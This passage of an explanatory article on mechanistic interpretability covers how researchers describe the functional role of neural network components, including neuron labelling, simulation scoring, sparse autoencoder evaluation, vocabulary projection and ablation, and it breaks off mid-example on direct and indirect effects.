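# Explaining Parts of a Neural Network by Their Functional Role When the Mechanism Is Unknown

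## What does it mean to explain part of a network by its role?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable settings. Training adjusts these settings using data until the function does something useful, such as continuing a text or naming the object in a picture. Researchers who look inside a trained network often describe a part by what it does for the whole network. They might report that one unit responds to the colour blue, or that pushing the network's internal state in one direction makes a chatbot refuse requests. Such a description gives the part's functional role, and it can be correct and useful even when nobody knows how the network's settings produce this behaviour.

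### The parts of a network

The settings are the network's weights, which stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the numbers that the network computes from its weights and a particular input, so they change from one input to the next. A neuron is the smallest unit that researchers usually study. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function. The classic choice is relu, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so relu(3) = 3 and relu(−3) = 0.

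Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, proposed a way of picturing what happens next that has become standard. Above each token runs a residual stream, a vector that starts out as the token's own and to which every layer adds its results:

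stream after a layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block is a set of neurons that processes each token position separately. Attention heads move information between positions. For each position, a head computes how much attention to give that token and each earlier one, then adds a weighted average of vectors computed from those tokens to the stream. One set of learned weights determines which tokens the head attends to, and another determines what it copies from them. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

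Since the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can study what any single term adds to it. But the terms that the architecture supplies are often hard to explain individually. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, and attention heads have the same problem. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special meaning either. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices to match without changing the network's behaviour. So researchers also study directions in activation space, each of which is a particular pattern across many coordinates.

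The sparse autoencoder is a popular tool for finding such directions. It is a second, small network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations by adding together a few directions from a long list. Each direction on the list is called a sparse autoencoder feature. The rebuilt activations are imperfect and leave out something the network uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment that replaced activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with versions rebuilt from a list of 16 million directions. The altered model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. Here, "component" means any internal part that someone singles out, whether a neuron, a head, a layer or a direction.

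### Why a fully visible network is still opaque

Anyone who has a network's weights can compute every activation on any input, and can rerun the network with any number in it changed. Neuroscientists have nothing like this access to a brain. Yet Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observed that neither they nor anyone they knew felt they understood how such networks work. The code that defines and trains an image classifier fits on a few screens, and the people who wrote it understand it. But to explain how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, they can only point to millions of weights and the operations that combine them.

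Lillicrap and Kording argue that a trained network's complete description is too long for a person to reason with because it cannot be compressed enough. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 different games, but a player needs only three rules to avoid ever losing. Nobody knows a comparably short list for Go, despite centuries of instructional books. The methods available in 2019 could not readily shrink networks trained to recognise everyday objects below about 100,000 free parameters, and people could not make sense of even the shrunken versions. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque when a scientist cannot know everything that bears on whether to trust its results, and *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) applies that term to trained networks whose formula is known exactly.

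Physicists can predict the behavior of a gas from its temperature and pressure without tracking each atom. Lillicrap and Kording doubt that a similar middle level of description would solve the problem for brains or for networks with comparable abilities. Gas atoms are interchangeable, but each cell or unit may have its own history, and no short summary of a network that has learned about a complicated world could do what the network does. Their argument is against a compact replacement for the whole network. A role description covers only one component and one thing the network can do, so it may be accurate even if nobody ever assembles enough of them to rebuild the network. The gap remains for the network as a whole, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that it may widen as models grow.

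### Cummins's definition of function

Explaining a component by its role requires distinguishing that role from the many other things the component does. Philosophers of biology worked on the same problem with organs. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping seems to be its function. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) argued that a function helps to explain something that the system containing the organ can do. He rejected the view, held by Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel around 1960, that naming a function explains why the organ is there. Cummins argued that circulation cannot explain the presence of hearts, because an artificial pump would also circulate the blood.

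His standard example is an assembly line, which has the capacity to turn out a product. An engineer explains this capacity by breaking production into tasks and showing how the tasks fit together. Each worker can do many things, but the worker's function on the line is whatever the engineer cites in the explanation. More generally, functions are relative to an analysis of how a system comes to have some capacity. A part has the function of doing F, relative to that analysis, if the part can do F in the system and the analysis accounts adequately for the capacity partly by citing this ability.

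Under this definition, a part can have a function even if nobody put it there for a purpose. Cummins imagines a stone that fell onto a mosaic by accident and has served local people for centuries as part of a sundial. Nobody put a neuron in its place for a purpose either, but we can still ask what it contributes. Functions are also relative to both a capacity and an analysis. If an assembly line makes several products, a skill that is irrelevant to one may be a worker's function with respect to another. The question "What does this neuron do?" is therefore incomplete unless we specify which ability of the network we are studying.

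Critics say the definition counts too many things as functions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives the example of a lump of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to act as a one-way valve, which seems to have a function by Cummins's definition. Cummins accepts that no absolute line separates functions from side effects, but argues that some analyses are worth more than others. An analysis explains more when the abilities of the parts are simpler than the ability of the whole and different in kind from it, so that the organisation of the parts is needed to explain how they produce that ability. This standard is useful for judging the labels that researchers attach to components. For example, pointing to a part that recognises dogs explains little about a network's ability to recognise dogs.

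### Role and mechanism

A part's role leaves open how the part carries it out. The heart and an artificial pump share a role but perform it differently. Explaining how a part performs its role means describing a mechanism. Following the philosophical literature, *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a mechanism as a set of entities and activities whose organisation produces the phenomenon. In a network, the entities are weights and activations, and the activities are computations. Cummins came to treat role and mechanism as two stages of one explanation. The first stage breaks a capacity down into simpler ones, and the second shows what in the system realises each of them. Philosophers disagree about whether the first stage alone explains anything.

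We can know the role of a direction in a network without knowing the mechanism behind it. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the residual stream that can steer a language model towards or away from refusing a request. Its role is its effect on refusal. But as Barez and colleagues note, the finding does not rule out other representations of refusal in the network, and the same model may encode refusal in a complex way across many layers. The steering also does not reveal which weights write to the direction or what later layers compute from it.

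What counts as a mechanism depends on the level of description. A neuroscientist may treat the firing of a nerve cell as a simple activity, while a colleague explains that firing by the opening and closing of ion channels. Williams and colleagues conclude that there need not be a single correct way to divide up a network. In an artificial network, the arithmetic at the bottom level is known completely, but nobody knows how particular groups of weights combine at the intermediate level to carry out a role. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates easily confused claims about whether a component matters to a behaviour, what it contributes, and how several components depend on one another. A researcher may establish the first without the second, or the second without the third.

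### Faithful and plausible descriptions

A component's role is usually described in words, and the description can be convincing even if it is false. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, urged researchers to distinguish between plausible interpretations, which convince people, and faithful ones, which reflect the process by which the model reached its output. A description of a single component is faithful if it accurately describes what the component does.

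Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text to show what drove a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither user performance nor human ratings can measure faithfulness. People who could judge whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

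Attention heads are a real example. The tokens that a head weights most heavily may not be the ones that matter, though it is natural to read them that way. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 in which Michel and colleagues removed heads one at a time. The heads with the highest average attention weights were not always the ones that the task depended on, and removing some prominent heads made almost no difference. Human habits of thought can also mislead. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned to add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. A person might do this by carrying, so a description of the network's parts in terms of carrying would have been easy to believe. It would have been wrong, because the network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers recognised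 only afterwards.

Jacovi and Goldberg expected no interpretation to be perfectly faithful, because every interpretation simplifies, so they called for measuring faithfulness by degree. This is still hard to do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the available tests rest on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models.

### Two networks that compute |x|

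A very small example shows how a description can be accurate about a component and still miss its role. Consider two networks that return the absolute value of a number, that is, the number without its sign:

- Network A computes relu(x) + relu(−x).
- Network B computes 2·relu(x) − x.

For x = 3, network A gives 3 + 0 and network B gives 6 − 3. For x = −3, both give 0 + 3. Their outputs are equal for every other x as well. Both networks contain the unit relu(x), which has the same activation in each for every input. We can remove that unit by setting its activation to zero, which researchers call ablation.

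| Input | Activation of relu(x) in A and B | Output of A and B | Output of A without relu(x) | Output of B without relu(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| −3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

In network A, the unit supplies the whole answer for positive numbers, and the rest of the network contributes nothing. In network B, when the input is 3, the other term, −x, gives −3, and the unit adds 6 to correct it. The description "responds to positive numbers" fits the unit in both networks, but "supplies the answer when the input is positive" fits only in A. We can't tell the two cases apart by observing when the unit fires or by studying the networks' inputs and outputs. The networks differ in what the rest of the network does with the unit's activation and in what it would produce without that activation.

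Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness assume two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The example also contradicts this assumption, because A and B compute identical predictions in different ways.

In a network this small, we can read the contribution directly from the formula. In a language model, a component's output passes through many further layers, and the same ambiguity is harder to spot. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of informal research notes, describes two features, found with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, that respond to the word "green" and related contexts. Both are active on the same token of the prompt "What is the color of grass?" They sit in similar layers, respond to similar texts and directly favour similar output words. Inhibiting the first changes the answer from green to red, but inhibiting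 the second does not change it. When the prompt is instead a request for the hex value of green, the code that web pages use for the colour, inhibiting the second feature changes the reply from the code for green to the code for blue. The second feature's role depends on which of the model's abilities we ask about, as Cummins's definition would lead us to expect.

### The two halves of a role description

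Sharkey and colleagues therefore divide the description of a component into what causes it to activate and what happens as a result. They say a description can give either, but preferably gives both. In networks A and B, relu(x) has the same causes but different consequences.

Sometimes we need to know both what activates a feature and how it affects the output to see its role. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) describes a feature that activates mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance. A researcher who looked only at those sentences would label it as a feature for such competition. But when active, it makes the model more likely to produce words related to war. Together, the two observations suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in commercial and social settings, as in "trade war"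 or "bidding war".

Even a description with both halves is at first a guess. Sharkey and colleagues divide the work into three steps: split the network into components, form hypotheses about what each one does, and test them. They criticize researchers for commonly treating the hypotheses as conclusions. If a test fails, the description may be badly worded, or the component may not be a real unit of the network's computation. The "war" description implies two testable predictions. New sentences about rival bidders should activate the feature more than sentences about gardening do, and raising its activation while the model writes about something else should introduce talk of war into the text.

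## How accurately can we say what a component responds to?

Researchers usually start describing a component by finding the inputs that activate it most. They run a large collection of texts or images through the network, record the component's activation for each, and look for a theme among the top examples. If the top ten texts all mention song titles, they label the component "song titles". Researchers were using this method on image networks by 2015, and most automatic labelling systems still begin with it. Such a label covers only what causes the component to activate, which is the first half of a role description.

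It is hard to describe accurately what a component responds to. A label can be too narrow and miss inputs that activate the component, or too broad and include inputs that don't activate it. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of an imaginary neuron that activates on pets. We show it six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. It activates on the dogs and the cat. We then compare four possible labels for the neuron.

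| Label | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the share of the neuron's activating pictures that fit the label. Precision is the share of the pictures fitting the label that activate the neuron. Overlap is the number of pictures that both fit the label and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one.

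People often check a label by judging whether it fits the top examples. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this check measures only recall. For a neuron that responds to pets, every top example is also an animal, so the label "animal" passes as easily as "pet".

### Simulation scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, replaced the human reader with a language model and gave each label a score. They worked at OpenAI and used GPT-4 to label neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. Their method has three steps:

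1. GPT-4 receives passages of text with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. The research group EleutherAI describes the format as a list with one token per line, followed by its activation.
2. GPT-4 receives the description without the real activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron will activate on each token of some passages. This is the simulation.
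3. A program compares the predicted activations with the real ones. Their correlation is the simulation score.

If a₁, a₂, … are the real activations on n tokens and s₁, s₂, … are the simulated ones, then:

simulation score = (1/n) × Σ (aᵢ − mean of a)(sᵢ − mean of s) / (standard deviation of a × standard deviation of s)

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the real activations, and a score of 0 means no linear relationship. The overall scale doesn't matter, so the simulator only has to get the pattern right.

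OpenAI's method for labelling neurons found a high-scoring label for very few of them. The company's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports labels for 307,200 neurons, with "over 1,000" scoring at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives a more precise figure of about 1,700, or roughly 0.6% of the total.

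OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that GPT-4's labels were worse than those written by people. Scores improved when GPT-4 thought of possible counterexamples and revised its label after seeing the neuron's activations on them. More capable models also wrote better labels. But some neurons may respond to so many things, or to something so unfamiliar, that no short description would fit.

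### Testing the best-scoring labels

OpenAI took a score of 0.8 to mean that a label accounted for most of a neuron's strongest activations. Huang and colleagues tested whether such labels were also accurate on texts chosen to expose mistakes. They randomly selected 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8 and built two sets of sentences for each.

The first set tested for labels that were too broad. GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model, listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and wrote a sentence around each one. If the label was right, the neuron should have activated on all of them. For the second set, the researchers searched a large body of text for words that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each one fitted the label. Any that didn't fit showed that the label was too narrow. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95% of them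 valid and removed the incorrect or ambiguous ones.

Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. In other words, the neurons failed to activate on about a third of the words that fitted their labels, and half of the words that did activate them fell outside the labels. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.56:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.50 / 1.14 ≈ 0.56

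The labels did contain real information, since randomly pairing labels with neurons gave an F1 of zero. But the simulation score didn't predict which of the 300 labels were most accurate, as its correlation with F1 was −0.1. All 300 had scores between 0.8 and 1, and a correlation within such a narrow range is usually weaker than one across all neurons, so the score may still separate good labels from terrible ones.

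Huang and colleagues also counted any activation above zero as a response, whereas OpenAI's claim was about the strongest activations. This stricter standard may explain some of the errors, but it clearly doesn't explain others. For example, GPT-4 had labelled one neuron "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When the researchers replaced words such as "minor" and "negligible" with opposites such as "major" and "drastic", the neuron activated about as strongly, which means it responded to both ends of a scale and the label named only one.

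Another neuron had the label "days of the week", which left out the preposition "on". The neuron activated on "Wednesday" in "on Wednesday", but often not on days without "on" before them. It also activated on "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed "on". In most cases where a label was too narrow, however, the other words that activated the neuron were unrelated to the label and formed a coherent group of their own, as we would expect if many of the neurons are polysemantic.

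Some labels were also too vague to test precisely. For example, it is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks, or whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or just the toppings. More than 30% of the labels in OpenAI's collection contained the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggested that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations because its expressions have fixed meanings. That would make errors easier to find, though it wouldn't make the explanations more likely to be true.

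All these tests concern what a neuron responds to. Huang and colleagues separately tested whether the neurons affected the output as their labels suggested, and found little evidence that they did.

### How a wrong label can get a perfect score

The high scores are compatible with the poor test results because, as Huang and colleagues explain, GPT-4's score for a label came from only ten texts, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. They imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "2000 and 2001".

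The five strongest texts all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. It will also be right about the random texts unless one of them contains "2001". If one text in a thousand does, the chance that at least one of the five random texts exposes the error is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ ≈ 0.005

That is about 0.5%, and in the other 99.5% of cases the wrong label can get a perfect score. A test that included "2000" and "2001" equally often would show a precision of only 0.5.

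Even finding the counterexample might not lower the score much. Suppose we simplify the activations to 1 for active and 0 for inactive, and count each text once. The neuron activates on five of the ten texts, while the label predicts activation on six. The correlation is then about 0.82, still above the threshold of 0.8.

Drawing more random texts would help only slowly, because most words are rare. It would take about 700 texts to have an even chance of including "2001". Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by generating test sentences from the label itself, so that each thing the label covered had a fair chance of appearing.

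### One direction, several meanings

The choice of texts also affects which label a researcher thinks of initially. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT turns a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, and they treated each number as a neuron. They collected 624,712 sentences from four sources: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and novels.

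The sentences that most activated neuron 221 differed between text collections, even though the model was the same. In the Quora questions, they were about the meaning of songs, including "Angel" by Eric Clapton. In the Wikipedia passages, they described events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. A researcher with only one of these collections could easily have given the neuron a confident but incomplete label.

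To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for patterns in each set of ten sentences, without telling them whether the sentences were random or the ones that activated a neuron most. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets and 14% of the random sets, so the patterns weren't simply imagined. But a neuron's patterns changed from one source to another, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four sources.

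The researchers repeated the exercise with random directions in the same 768-dimensional space. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the resulting sets of top examples, slightly more than for the neurons. A clear theme among the top examples is therefore poor evidence that a direction is a special unit of the network.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the illusion to how BERT places similar sentences close together in its representation space, so the ten that lie furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. Each source also occupies its own region of the space, so the same direction picks out a different group of similar sentences in each. Annotators' mistakes explain some of the rest.

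Some directions did have a more general meaning. For example, as sentences activated one neuron more strongly, the word "quick" became steadily rarer. About 27% of the word-neuron pairs the researchers tested showed such a trend in the novels, but only 7.4% did in both the novels and the Wikipedia question set. A label that holds in only one kind of text can still be useful there if it includes that restriction. The researchers recommended testing every label on several datasets.

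### Which scores can detect a wrong label?

By 2025, researchers were using many formulas to score labels, often without saying why they chose one over another. Oikarinen and colleagues ran two simple tests on 18 of them. Both tests start with a correct label and a record of which inputs it applies to. The missing labels test removes a random half of those inputs from the record, which makes the label too narrow. The extra labels test makes the label too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases.

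Only five of the 18 scores passed every check: correlation, cosine similarity, the overlap measure from the pet example, F1, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Many of the others barely changed after these large alterations to the labels.

Correlation passed the checks when the researchers calculated it on an unbiased sample of inputs, but failed when they used a mixture of top examples and random ones, as Bills and colleagues had done. The weakness in simulation scoring therefore came from its choice of texts, as the "2000 and 2001" example suggests. Oikarinen and colleagues also recommend scoring a label on data that weren't used to write it. They describe their checks as necessary but not sufficient, so a score that passes both may still miss other errors.

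### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Researchers have largely shifted from studying neurons to studying sparse autoencoder features, partly because features are less often polysemantic. An autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features or more, so the cost of labelling them matters. EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of GPT-2 would cost about $200,000 with earlier methods, but $1,300 with its own pipeline and the open-weight model Llama 3.1.

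Pipelines that use less compute usually replace simulation with a yes-or-no task. In detection scoring, a language model reads the label and picks out the texts that contain activating tokens. In fuzzing, each text has either the activating tokens or the wrong tokens marked, and the model identifies which texts are marked correctly.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether good scores show that a feature reflects something the network has learned. They trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia models, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies of those models with random weights, which had learned nothing about language. As a control, they fed the trained models random noise in place of each token's vector, so that a word no longer had a consistent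 representation.

For each autoencoder, Llama 3.1 wrote labels for 100 features and took the fuzzing test. The control scored close to chance. The random networks scored about as well as the trained ones in many settings, particularly for the larger models. Trained networks had a clearer advantage in the smallest models, which agrees with an earlier Anthropic result on single-layer transformers.

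The labels for random networks weren't necessarily wrong. A network with random weights still turns the same word into the same vector, and language has structure before any model processes it, so an autoencoder can find a direction that activates on one word. The label "the word *green*" may describe that direction perfectly. A high score shows that we can predict when a feature activates, but not that training produced the feature or that the network uses it.

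Heap and colleagues found a difference in the kinds of features that was not visible in the average label score. Features in the random networks tended to activate on one token or a few, however deep the layer, while those in the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as features for more abstract concepts would.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. Each feature has weights that determine when it activates and a direction that it adds to the rebuilt activations. In some versions, the researchers fixed either the weights or the directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they let the directions change, but only within about 37 degrees of their random starting points.

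These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on automatic labelling, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. This kind of score is the share of unseen texts for which a judge model correctly predicts whether the feature will activate, as *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) explains. The restricted versions also came close to the fully trained ones on tests of how well the features identify concepts and how precisely they can be used to edit facts. None of them was completely random, because the unfrozen parts could learn to compensate, but the comparison still shows that an autoencoder can score well without discovering the right directions.

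Nobody knows the right directions in a real model, so Korznikov and colleagues also created artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. When some directions appeared far more often than others, as features do in real models, all four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. However, three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, mostly the most common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%, and 99.9% in an easier version where every direction was equally common. So autoencoders can find the true directions under favourable conditions, but reproducing the activations well doesn't guarantee that they have.

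Scoring components against human annotations can help. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) used two image collections in which people had already labeled the concepts in each picture. Its two matching scores and another measure, TAPAScore, clearly separated trained autoencoders from untrained ones and from random activations. Several existing measures didn't, and one rated the untrained autoencoder higher than the trained one. This approach is limited by its need for annotations, because nobody can list in advance every concept a language model might represent.

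### Several labels for one neuron

If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, a single label will either leave some out or become too vague. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of AI agents to separate the meanings. One agent reads the top examples and writes down every plausible pattern. Another splits that description into single conditions, such as "activates on the # symbol in Python comments". A third groups similar conditions, and each group becomes a separate meaning. A final agent rewrites the label for each meaning up to five times, guided by the scores of earlier attempts.

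The researchers applied this to 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three open models. They found around five meanings per neuron in Llama 3.1 8B and between two and three in the other two models. Rewriting the labels raised the correlation between predicted and real activations by about 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. In an early layer of Llama, the correlation rose from 0.453 to 0.508.

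These gains are relative to the same system without the rewriting step. Liu and colleagues compare the descriptions with those from an earlier labelling method by showing examples side by side. The final agent selects labels by the same score it is meant to improve, so some of the gain could come from choosing labels that scored well by chance. Since the system starts with texts that strongly activate the neuron, it is better suited to finding meanings that a label leaves out than to catching labels that are too broad.

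An earlier method had described a Llama neuron as responding to the names of certain American cities, such as Corvallis and Stillwater, often near a mention of a university. NeuronScope gave the same neuron three labels: the token "Rolla" (a city in Missouri), towns linked to notable institutions or events, and any town or city in the world. The third label includes most of what the second covers, but it implies that the neuron responds to many more places. We could test this by writing sentences about Nairobi, Osaka and hundreds of other places, as Huang and colleagues did with their generated sentences.

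### Statistical guarantees

A label may also look best only because of the particular inputs in the test set. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how large this risk is. They treat labelling as machine learning in reverse, because it searches a list of concepts for the one that best matches a neuron, whereas training searches for a network that matches a human concept. The mathematical limits on how far a trained model's test results can differ from its true performance therefore apply to labels too.

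The simplest case uses accuracy, the share of inputs on which the label and the neuron agree. Suppose there are |C| candidate labels and n randomly chosen inputs. With probability at least 1 − δ, every label's measured accuracy is within r of its true accuracy, where:

r = √( ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n )

The winning label could have been overestimated by as much as r and the true best one underestimated by as much as r, so the winner falls short of the best by at most 2r. With 1,000 candidates, 10,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, r is about 0.023 and 2r is about 0.046.

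Accuracy gives a tight guarantee, but it is a poor measure for neurons that rarely activate. If a neuron activates on 1% of pictures, a label for something that appears in none of them is 99% accurate. Accuracy isn't among the five measures that passed Oikarinen and colleagues' checks. Overlap did pass, but its guarantee depends only on the pictures that activate the neuron or show the concept. If there are 500 of these among the 10,000, r rises to about 0.10 and the maximum shortfall to about 0.21, so rare concepts need much more data.

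Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a component's label is. They repeatedly draw new test sets from the original one, allowing the same picture to appear more than once, and run the labelling method on each. If the top label keeps changing, they report a set of likely labels instead of one. In a test with 100 repetitions on ResNet-50, an image classifier, the labelling method NetDissect gave fairly consistent and concrete labels, while another method, CLIP-Dissect, gave a wider range, including abstract ones such as "fostering".

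This set is guaranteed to contain the right label only if that label was among the candidates and beats every other candidate by a clear margin. The test inputs must also come from the same source as the inputs we care about. Resampling Quora questions would never have revealed that BERT's neuron 221 responded to dated events on Wikipedia. Yan and colleagues give a medical example, in which doctors might believe that a neuron in an X-ray model detects cloudy areas in the lungs when it responds to markings added by a particular hospital. If every test image came from that hospital, the label could be wrong even with a narrow statistical margin.

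### Testing the whole range of activations

Most of the scores above treat a feature as either active or inactive, or depend on a few well-chosen texts. In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) explain how both practices can hide mistakes. Suppose a feature activates on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. It will probably never activate in a small random sample, so a judge who always answers "inactive" would get every question right, whatever the label says. If the judge instead predicts the strength of the activation on a fixed scale, one extreme value can stretch the scale so much that large differences among the other values disappear.

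Their alternative, DAME, divides each feature's inputs into low, medium and high activation. It gives a language model the label and one example from each group, and asks it to rank the examples by activation. Random guessing would succeed one time in six. In a controlled test on 80 artificial features, the researchers compared correct labels with false ones that swapped medium and high activations. DAME scored the correct label higher for all 80 features, compared with 67 for scoring on a fixed scale and no more than 22 for yes-or-no scoring.

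Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 sparse autoencoders, sampling over 28,000 features. They paid special attention to dominant features, which account for a large share of the total activation and so strongly influence any explanation built from features. Using the labels, the model ordered all three examples correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The difference is small and didn't appear in two of the seven autoencoder designs, but it persisted when they changed the models that wrote and judged the labels. Even for the less dominant features, the label was not enough to get the order right in more than a third of cases.

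DAME is better at detecting labels that ignore differences in strength, but it could still miss some that are too broad. An example is the label "2000 and 2001" for the neuron that activates on "2000". Texts containing "2001" belong in the neuron's low group, but a random draw from that group would hardly ever include one. Generating examples from the label is still the more direct way to find this error.

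Zhang and Wang also found pairs of features with different triggers but similar directions. In one autoencoder for a small Pythia model, one feature activated on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". The first activated 316 times and the second 57 times, but they activated together only seven times, so labels based on their inputs would treat them as separate. Zhang and Wang then added each direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither feature was naturally active. Each direction raised the model's score for "aim" as the next word in most of the prompts, and the average increases were similar.

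## How do researchers find out what a component contributes to the output?

Zhang and Wang's two features responded to different inputs but raised the score of the same word, an effect that no label based on their inputs would show. To find such effects, researchers either work out from the weights what a component adds to the output, or change its activation and see how the output changes.

### Projecting onto the vocabulary

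The cheapest method doesn't require running the model at all. It uses the unembedding matrix, which turns the final residual stream into next-token scores, called logits. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can apply the same matrix to the vector that one component adds. For a direction v, Gur-Arieh and colleagues calculate:

scores = W × LayerNorm(v)

W is the unembedding matrix, and LayerNorm is the rescaling step the model applies just before W. The direction promotes the tokens with the highest scores and suppresses those with the lowest. For example, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, projected a direction for desperation in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. It promoted "desperate", "urgent" and "bankrupt" and suppressed "pleased" and "enjoyed".

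The projection captures only the direct effect, meaning what the vector contributes if it reaches the end of the network unchanged. It leaves out any effect the vector has by changing what later layers compute. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions based on the projection predicted a feature's effects poorly in early layers and better in later ones, where fewer layers remain to process the vector.

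### Removing a component

Ablation tests whether the output depends on a component, so it requires a numerical measure of the output. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Their main measure was the logit difference, the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". It averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

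The ablation effect is the average change in such a measure when we replace the component's activation:

ablation effect = average over inputs of (measure in the intact model − measure after the replacement)

A positive effect means that the component supports the behaviour on those inputs, and a negative one means that it works against it. There are three common replacements:

- **Zero.** This is simple, but zero may be a value that the component never takes. Later layers may rely on its usual average as a constant, so setting it to zero can disrupt unrelated work. Wang and colleagues got noisy results this way.
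- **An average.** This removes whatever varies across a set of reference texts and keeps whatever is constant.
- **The value from another input.** This swaps in an activation that the component really produces.

The choice of reference texts determines what information averaging removes. In all of Wang and colleagues' test sentences, one name appears twice. An average over those sentences would preserve the information that some name was repeated, which later layers could use for the task. The researchers instead averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three different names.

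*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes ablation as evidence that a component is necessary, but only under the tested conditions. On other inputs, another component might compensate for the loss.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

Taking the replacement value from another input is also called activation patching. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with a clean input that the model handles correctly and a corrupted version with a small edit that changes the right answer. The researcher reruns the clean input with one component's activation taken from the corrupted run. If the logit difference falls sharply, the component carried something the answer depended on.

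The result also depends on whether later components are allowed to respond. Suppose head A adds 4 to the logit difference, and a later head B reads A's output and adds half as much again, which is 2. Together they give 6. We can then measure three effects of A:

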